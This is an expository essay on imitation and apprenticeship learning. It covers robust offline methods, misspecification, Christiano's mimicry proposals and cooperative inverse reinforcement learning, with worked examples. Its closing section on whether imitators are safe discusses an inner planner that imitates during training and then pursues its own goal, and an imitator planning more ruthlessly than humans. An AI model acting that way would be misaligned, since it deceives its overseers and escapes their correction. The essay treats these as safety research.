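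Whether GAIL, which minimises a Jensen–Shannon divergence, also fails on this process depends on the numbers, although Doko and colleagues say that it does fail. With the numbers above, the expert's policy minimises the divergence. If the slow action moves on only one time in ten, the policy that minimises it takes the fast action with probability 0.17.

When every state has a demonstration, the mismatch is easy to correct because the designer knows the expert's whole policy and the transition probabilities. The designer can solve the flow equations for the expert's true occupancies and use those instead of the recorded proportions. The problem is harder when the demonstrations leave some states out, as they usually do.

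### Keeping every policy that agrees with the recorded actions

Doko and colleagues' Robust Offline Imitation Learning (ROIL) addresses that case. It ignores how often each state-action pair appears and uses the recordings only to rule out policies. Let 𝒫 be the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the flow constraints and, in each demonstrated state, give zero occupancy to every action other than the recorded one. These constraints are all linear. If the expert is deterministic and the recorded actions are its own, its occupancy measure lies in 𝒫.

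Any member of 𝒫 might be the expert's, so the apprentice minimises its worst gap over all of them as well as over the costs:

min over μ in 𝒫 of max over μ′ in 𝒫 and w of Σ_i w_i ⟨μ − μ′, c_i⟩, with |w_1| + … + |w_k| ≤ 1.

The adversary now chooses both the expert's occupancies μ′ and the weights w, and the objective multiplies the two together. It is linear in each of them separately but not concave in both at once, so a search for the maximum could stop at a local one. The following steps avoid the search:

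1. Fix μ and let the adversary choose the best μ′ for each w. The result is a maximum of linear functions of w, so it is convex in w.
2. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and a convex function is never larger at an average than at the largest of the points averaged. Some corner of the weight set is therefore a worst case.
3. The weight set has 2k corners. Each one puts a weight of 1 or −1 on a single basis cost.
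4. For each c_i, find the lowest and highest expected costs, l_i and h_i, that any member of 𝒫 reaches. This takes 2k ordinary linear programs.
5. Minimise t over μ in 𝒫, subject to ⟨μ, c_i⟩ − l_i ≤ t and h_i − ⟨μ, c_i⟩ ≤ t for each i.

The last step is about as large as the original apprenticeship program. Its optimal t is also an upper bound on how much the apprentice's cost exceeds the expert's, provided that the expert is in 𝒫 and the true cost is in the class.

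Lazzati and Metelli describe worst-case planning over the rewards that fit an expert as generally hard to compute, because it maximises a convex function. Doko and colleagues' weight set makes that maximisation easy because it has few corners. If each weight could range independently from −1 to 1, there would be 2^k corners, over a billion for 30 basis costs.

If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its k expected basis costs, the plausible experts fill a polytope inside the larger polytope of all policies. ROIL picks the plausible point that minimises the distance to the farthest plausible point, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. This point is a Chebyshev centre, the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the set, and with this distance the ball is a cube. Each newly demonstrated state shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Once every state has been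 demonstrated, only the expert's point is left, so ROIL recovers the expert in the two-state process.

ROIL also corrects the mistake caused by the faulty camera, because one recording from the start is enough to establish the short route there. However, it can't improve on the expert in any demonstrated state. It also treats every recorded action as the one the expert would normally choose, so it suits a teacher who picks difficult states but not one who makes detours or loops for the learner's benefit.

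If the expert randomises, Doko and colleagues suggest requiring the apprentice's probability of each action to be within some tolerance of the action's recorded frequency. Multiplying both sides by the state's total occupancy makes this constraint linear. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the coin-tosser example, the apprentice could wait with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and take the long route with probability at most 0.1.

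### One unseen state

Doko and colleagues also give an example in which ROIL does badly. From the start state, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. The cost is 0 in the start state, −1 in the good state and 1 in the bad state. This cost function is the only basis cost, and either sign is allowed. The expert always goes to the good state, and the recordings contain many visits to that state but none to the start state.

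With a discount factor of 1/2, the plausible experts' costs range from −1/2 to 1/2. The centre of this range is 0, so ROIL chooses its first action by coin toss, and its cost is 1/2 higher than the expert's. This is half of the largest possible gap, and one missing state is enough to cause it. Adding a demonstration from the bad state wouldn't help, because the expert's behaviour there doesn't reveal how it acts at the start.

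The original program succeeds on this example because all the recorded pairs come from the good state, and going there is the best way to match them. But the recordings are a valid reason to go to the good state only if they come from it because the expert went there, rather than because someone chose to record there.

ROIL's failure also depends on the two-sided class. If the designer knows that the listed cost is bad, the adversary can no longer give it a weight of −1. Only the inequality with l_i remains, and minimising t sends the apprentice to the good state. Knowing the signs of the weights helps less when basis costs conflict. In the route example with nothing recorded at the start, the one-sided version compares the apprentice with the fastest plausible expert on time and with the safest on risk. The apprentice then takes the short route with probability 1/3. For a traveller who cares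 only about time, the resulting cost is 1/6 higher than if the apprentice always took the short route.

Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, the average of a bounded set of rewards that fit the expert, also ignores how often a state-action pair appears. For a deterministic expert, it amounts to a cost of 0 for the recorded action in a demonstrated state, 1 for every other action there, and 1 − 1/|A| for all actions in an unseen state. In the example above, the good state costs 0 and the unseen bad state costs 1/2, so the apprentice chooses correctly. If the recordings also include the bad state, both states cost 0 and the choice is again arbitrary.

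### Using actions and frequencies together

The failures of the two programs suggest combining them. Doko and colleagues keep only those members of 𝒫 whose expected basis costs are all within ε of the recorded averages, and find the centre of this smaller set. If the recorded averages are within η of the expert's true ones, the apprentice satisfies

ρ_true(π_A) ≤ ρ_true(π_E) + η + ε.

The apprentice's policy is in the set, so each of its basis costs is within ε of the recorded average, which is within η of the expert's basis cost. The true cost is a weighted sum of the basis costs, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the apprentice's true cost is within ε + η of the expert's.

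Setting ε = η keeps the expert in the set and gives a bound of 2η, essentially the same as for the original program. The proof doesn't use the recorded actions or the choice of centre, so the bound holds for every policy in the set and doesn't show the benefit of combining the methods. In the example with the unseen start, the recorded average is −1 and the expert's cost is −1/2, so η = 1/2 and the bound is 1, which no policy's gap exceeds anyway. The combined method with ε = 1/2 still recovers the expert exactly, because no other policy is close enough to the recorded average.

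The designer doesn't know η, so Doko and colleagues suggest setting ε to the distance from the recorded averages to the nearest policy of any kind, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. In the two-state process this distance is 1/8, but the only policy that agrees with the recorded actions is 1/6 away. With a constant below 4/3, the set is therefore empty and the program has no solution. The designer can use this outcome to detect that the recorded actions and frequencies contradict each other.

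Another version, ROIL-P, assumes that the expert is nearly optimal. It draws random cost weights, keeps the 10% under which the recorded averages look closest to optimal, and minimises the worst gap over those. This makes the apprentice less cautious, but the result again depends on the recorded frequencies. Suppose that, in the route example, the camera at the start records too much and supplies 80% of the pairs. The expert who always takes the short route then looks suboptimal for every weight on time below 1, although that route is optimal for all weights from 2/3 upwards.

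### The gridworld comparison

Doko and colleagues compared five methods on a 40 by 40 grid whose coloured cells determine the reward. The expert was optimal for randomly drawn weights. The methods were ROIL, ROIL-P, the linear program LPAL with signed weights, GAIL without its entropy term, and a simple form of behaviour cloning that acts at random in states missing from the recorded data. They averaged the results over 10 random seeds, with up to 10,000 recorded pairs.

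In the first test, LPAL learned from the expert's own trajectories. It did very well and improved with more data. In the second, the states came from a uniformly random policy, and the expert supplied the action for each. LPAL and the other frequency-matching methods did badly in this test, and more data did not reliably help them. ROIL and ROIL-P did well in both tests. Plain ROIL was quite conservative when there were few recordings, and ROIL-P was significantly better.

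This comparison is more informative for the small datasets. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so 10,000 evenly spread recordings would cover each cell about six times. The expert's action would then be known in almost every cell, and plain copying would also be nearly exact. The expert is also optimal, which favours ROIL-P because it assumes an optimal expert.

### When the dynamics are unknown

ROIL needs the transition probabilities. Without them, the obvious choice is to copy the expert's actions. This works in the two-state process, but distorted recordings can still cause problems when the learner's policy can't fit every state. Seo and colleagues show this by adapting an older example. In a run of 10 steps, a learner makes a mistake at the first step half the time and never recovers, so it loses an average of 5 of the 10 available points. If the starting state makes up 1% of the recordings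 instead of 10%, the learner's error rate on the recordings is only 0.5%.

The DrilDICE method copies actions but lets an adversary reweight the recorded pairs to make the copying error as large as possible. The reweighted shares must satisfy the flow constraints, since otherwise the adversary could put all the weight on one state. A penalty also keeps the shares close to the recorded ones. As in the saddle-point form, a value for each state enforces the flow constraints, and the method estimates these values from recorded transitions. A pair gets more weight if the learner errs on it or in the states that tend to follow.

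Seo and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with several kinds of distortion. The table shows scores for a two-legged walker when the recordings over-represent certain parts of each run, averaged over five repetitions. A random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. The DemoDICE method matches the recorded distribution.

| Recorded steps | Plain copying | DemoDICE | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
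| Evenly spread | 29.0 | 21.7 | 81.2 |
| Mostly early | 61.5 | 52.0 | 84.3 |
| Mostly middle | 6.7 | 7.4 | 52.6 |
| Mostly late | 8.1 | 7.4 | 48.2 |

Across 30 such settings on three robots, including some with data that over-represented certain states or actions, DrilDICE had the highest average score in 28. DemoDICE beat plain copying in only 13, so matching a distorted distribution hurt more often than it helped. But reweighting can't make up for missing data. On another robot, a simulated cheetah, no method scored above 6 when most of the recorded steps came from the middle or the end of each run.

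## When the apprentice cannot do what the expert does: Christiano's proposal

The argument that α* is never positive assumes that the apprentice can copy the expert, but a robot often cannot. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues give several reasons in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025). A car may miss the hand gestures that human drivers recognise at junctions. A humanoid robot's body differs from a person's, and even two robots of the same model differ because of wear. The resulting loss is called misspecification error, and neither more data nor a better algorithm reduces it.

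Suppose a barrier in the route example closes the short route to the apprentice but not to the expert. If the expert always takes the short route, its time cost is 0, while the apprentice's is at least 1/4, so α* = 1/4. But α* can be negative even when the apprentice cannot do what the expert does. Always taking the long route is still better than the coin-tossing expert on both time and risk, so with a one-sided class α* only rises from −1/6 to −1/12.

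### Passing as human

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano interprets Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm as a game. An evaluator looks for weights that separate the human's behaviour from everything the machine has tried so far. The machine then looks for a policy that the evaluator classifies as human. Here the weights are a classifier for human-like behaviour and need not be the human's true reward. Christiano wanted to see the support vector machine replaced with neural networks, which is roughly what GAIL does.

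He is interested in this game for safety reasons. A machine that copies its user "never does anything you wouldn't do", he writes in *Against mimicry*, and this rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* adds that the machine only tries to win a guessing game, so only the human chooses actions for their effects on the world. If the evaluator can recognise a catastrophe, it will treat one as a sign that the machine is acting, so the machine has a reason to avoid causing one.

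This approach works if the machine can do what the expert does. Christiano points out that Abbeel and Ng guarantee this by assuming that their learner can optimise any linear reward as well as the human can.

In Christiano's example of what happens otherwise, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star that the machine cannot learn to collect. The evaluator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. A machine trained on that rule keeps trying to collect stars and may end with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

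The same thing happens in the route example with the coin-tossing expert, a two-sided class and the short route closed to the apprentice. If v is the occupancy of the long route, the flow constraints give waiting an occupancy of 1 − 2v. The apprentice's time cost is then 1 − 3v/2 and its risk cost is 0, so

gap = max(|2/3 − 3v/2|, 1/3).

The second number is the risk cost that the apprentice cannot match, and it is the same for every v. The first number is at most 1/3 whenever v is at least 2/9. So α* = 1/3, and every v from 2/9 to 1/2 attains it, although the time cost falls from 2/3 to 1/4 over that range. At v = 2/9, the apprentice waits with probability 5/7 at every step and has twice the expert's time cost, yet this policy has the same objective value in the linear program as leaving at once. The dual puts all the weight on the negative of risk, which amounts to identifying the expert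 as whoever takes the short route.

Other cost classes don't leave time undetermined:

| Cost class | Chance of waiting | Time cost | α* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0 | 1/4 | −1/12 |
| Two-sided | Anything from 0 to 5/7 | 1/4 to 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Euclidean ball | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All bounded costs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the Euclidean distance, which still shrinks when the time costs get closer. If the projection method starts from the policy of always taking the long route, it matches the expert's time cost exactly after one step. The algorithm is therefore less fragile than the star example suggests, as long as the designer keeps the mixture of policies. The final weights are zero on time, so a machine trained afresh on those weights alone might wait forever, which is the situation Christiano describes.

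### Carrying behaviour into a new environment

The last row of the table follows a method that Lazzati and Metelli use for comparison in their paper on reward centroids. The expert acted in one environment, and the apprentice must act in another with different transitions and perhaps an extra constraint. Their linear program is to

minimise Σ |μ(s, a) − μ_E(s, a)| over μ, subject to

- the flow constraints of the new environment,
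- ⟨μ, c⟩ ≤ b for a known cost c and a budget b,
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state-action pair.

The expert's occupancy measure μ_E comes from the old environment. Closing the short route is the same as setting the risk budget to 0. The solution then has an occupancy of 1/3 each for waiting, the long route and the final state. The apprentice tosses the same coin as the expert but takes the long route on tails. With a risk budget of 0.1, it waits half the time, takes the short route with probability 0.15 and the long route with probability 0.35. In both cases it keeps the expert's habit of waiting, even though nobody may have wanted that.

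Lazzati and Metelli tried the program on a 10 by 10 grid where, in the new environment, each arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that copied the expert's actions directly behaved more or less meaninglessly. The program instead found actions that took the agent to the states where the expert had spent its time. When constraints blocked some cells, the agent still reached those states by going around them. When the agent planned with the centroid, which treats all the expert's states alike, it went to nearer ones unless the discount factor was very high.

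Espinosa-Dice and colleagues bound how much the true cost can suffer when the occupancies don't match, for a learner that knows the dynamics and chooses from a finite set of policies. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most three times the smallest L1 distance between the expert's occupancy and that of any policy in the set, plus a sampling error. In the route example that distance is 2/3, so the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. The apprentice actually does 1/6 worse than the expert on time and 1/3 better on risk.

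### When the closest imitation is the wrong one

Christiano's main objection to imitation concerns a robot that stacks blocks. The human stacks them in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail just as the human does. He argues that, by many natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time.

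The measures discussed earlier mostly support his claim. If we treat each trial as one of three outcomes (fast success, slow success and failure), the Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises is lower for a robot that always fails (1.19) than for one that fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly (1.32). The L1 distance is 1.9 for both robots.

If failure is the only basis cost, a two-sided class makes the robot fail 5% of the time, as the human does, and a one-sided class makes it never fail. In both cases the robot stacks the blocks slowly, which the human never does, and Christiano says this is what we really want. He concludes that it is sensible to fall back on maximising some objective, and names inverse reinforcement learning as one way to do it. But a robot that maximises an objective no longer has the simple guarantee that made copying attractive.

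### Meeting halfway

Christiano proposes that the machine still imitate the human, but that the human also change how they do the task. Both attempt it, and the evaluator guesses which is which. The machine tries to pass as the human, who tries to pass as the machine as far as completing the task allows. In the video game, the human player stops collecting stars, the evaluator learns a new rule for telling them apart, and the process repeats.

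In the route example, the human can see from the dual weights that taking the short route distinguishes them from the apprentice. If the human takes the long route without waiting, its time cost is 1/4 and its risk cost is 0. The apprentice can match both, so α* returns to 0, and only one policy attains it. A traveller who cares only about time loses 1/4 by demonstrating this way, but no apprentice kept off the short route could have done better.

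The remedy requires a way of doing the task that both the human and the machine can manage. Christiano calls what both can do the "intersection" of their abilities. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving. The human must also understand the evaluator's criteria. If the evaluator uses linear weights, the human can read the coefficients, but a neural network may have to produce explanations of its judgements, or the human may have to learn by trial and error.

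Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, tested a version of this idea with people. Participants demonstrated tasks by moving a hand-held gripper, which let them make motions too quick for the robot. The system had learned two models from the robot's own movements. One estimates the command that would produce a demonstrated change of position, and the other predicts where that command would take the robot. The system judges a motion more feasible when the prediction is closer to the demonstration. The gripper vibrated when a motion exceeded the robot's limits, and a colour-coded display afterwards showed which parts to correct. In experiments with 15 participants and two tasks, the full method improved imitation performance by a factor of more than 3.2 over learning without feasibility feedback. The experiment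 supports changing the demonstrations, but it doesn't test the rest of Christiano's game because it had no evaluator for the human to fool.

When the expert is a trained policy, the adjustment can be automatic. A teacher trained in simulation often has information that its student lacks, such as exact distances to obstacles. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable" because the student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) addresses this problem by penalising the teacher during training for acting in ways the student can't predict.

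The alternative is to leave the expert's behaviour unchanged and filter its data. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes methods that discard demonstrations the learner cannot reproduce, or give them less weight. This can go badly wrong when those demonstrations are the good ones. Discarding the human's quick successes at stacking blocks leaves only failures. In the route example, discarding the steps that use the short route leaves only the steps spent waiting at the start.

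### Demonstrations meant to teach

A demonstrator may also act suboptimally to show what it wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models apprenticeship as a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

In their example, the human's reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert acting alone makes two staples. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. Had the human made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore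 make one of each, which loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's items.

The same comparison gives the exact range of θ over which the human should make one of each. Making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples gives (2 + 90)(1 − θ). The first is larger when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, whereas an expert acting alone makes one of each only when θ is exactly 1/2. So expert demonstrations are not always the best response to a robot that expects them.

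Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate rule for larger problems. The demonstrator computes the average features that the robot would expect from somebody with the true reward, then chooses a single trajectory that balances high reward against closeness to those averages. They tested this on a grid with 3 or 10 reward features and 500 random rewards. The robot inferred the reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then acted from a random starting point. In the illustrated case, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both good areas. Instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret, which is the reward the robot loses by not knowing the true one. They worked best when the robot expected the human to be good but not perfect. The demonstrators were simulated, and the rule for choosing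 trajectories was designed for this kind of learner.

An apprentice that minimises the worst-case gap would use these demonstrations poorly. It takes their average costs as its benchmark, so any performance the human gives up to teach makes the benchmark easier to beat.

### Can imitation go beyond the expert?

Christiano writes that Abbeel and Ng's framework will never do better than the expert and will reproduce every linearly measurable quirk. For matching, this is correct to within ε as long as the apprentice can match the expert. When it can't, even an apprentice with a two-sided cost class can do better than the expert. For example, when the short route is closed, always taking the long route is one of the optimal solutions, and it does better than the coin-tossing expert on both time and risk. With a one-sided class, Christiano's claim is wrong whether or not the short route is open.

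*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* likewise says that agents across imitation learning are, by design, not generally intended to outperform the expert. Christiano's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* defines a "conservative" apprentice as one that must do at least as well as the expert under every preference in some large class, which is the worst-case objective in words. He says this effectively forces close imitation, which is true if the class is rich enough and includes preferences of both signs. He also allows for stronger assumptions about the expert's preferences, and fixing the signs of the basis costs is one.

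Christiano has a different answer to the objection that imitation stops at human level. He proposes that the machine imitate a human who has AI assistants, which can be trained in the same way. A chess player, for instance, might use assistants that evaluate moves and identify key considerations. Each generation of machines then helps produce better demonstrations for the next.

The assistants lower the expert's cost, which also lowers the guaranteed bound on the apprentice's cost. But each round of imitation adds error, so the assistance must improve the demonstrations by more than that error. Christiano calls it a big open question whether this approach can use all the AI abilities available. He also admits that in some domains the procedure would reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning with a superfluous and expensive human in the loop. The bigger problem, in his view, is that learning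 to imitate somebody is often harder than achieving the goal by other means.

### Is an imitator safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A machine that did both would therefore be imitating humans very poorly, which an advanced learner should not do. Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections, three of which are especially relevant here.

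Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a good imitator of human decisions has to learn something like human planning, and may learn it slightly wrong. It might leave out the limits on how far ahead people plan, and so pursue its goals much more ruthlessly than people do. Krueger also gives reasons to doubt this, including that small errors in imitation may be harmless. Cohen and Hutter reply that people's recorded behaviour looks nothing like unlimited planning, so a learner that fits all its data can tell the two apart. This reply is convincing for a learner that has finished training, but less so for one that learns to plan before it learns the human limits.

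Christiano himself raised another objection. A predictor that considers every simple explanation of its data might give substantial weight to the explanation that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data. It would then copy any harmful "mistakes" those beings chose to insert. Cohen and Hutter answer that explanations without those beings are simpler.

The third objection, from Hubinger and colleagues, is that a planner hidden inside the network might imitate perfectly during training and pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would contribute nothing to the predictions beyond approving the output of the part that imitates, so training should gradually remove it or repurpose it. They concede that this argument is not conclusive.

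Their basic argument assumes a good imitation, which the block-stacking robot cannot provide. Its failures are harmless, but they show that "never does anything you wouldn't do" is a weaker guarantee when the machine can copy only some of what the human does. The argument also doesn't apply to a machine that pursues a reward while staying close to an imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a learned model of a trusted policy does not reliably restrain an advanced agent.

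A one-sided apprentice is even less constrained, because nothing in its objective keeps it close to the expert's behaviour. Its safety depends on the designer's list of basis costs.
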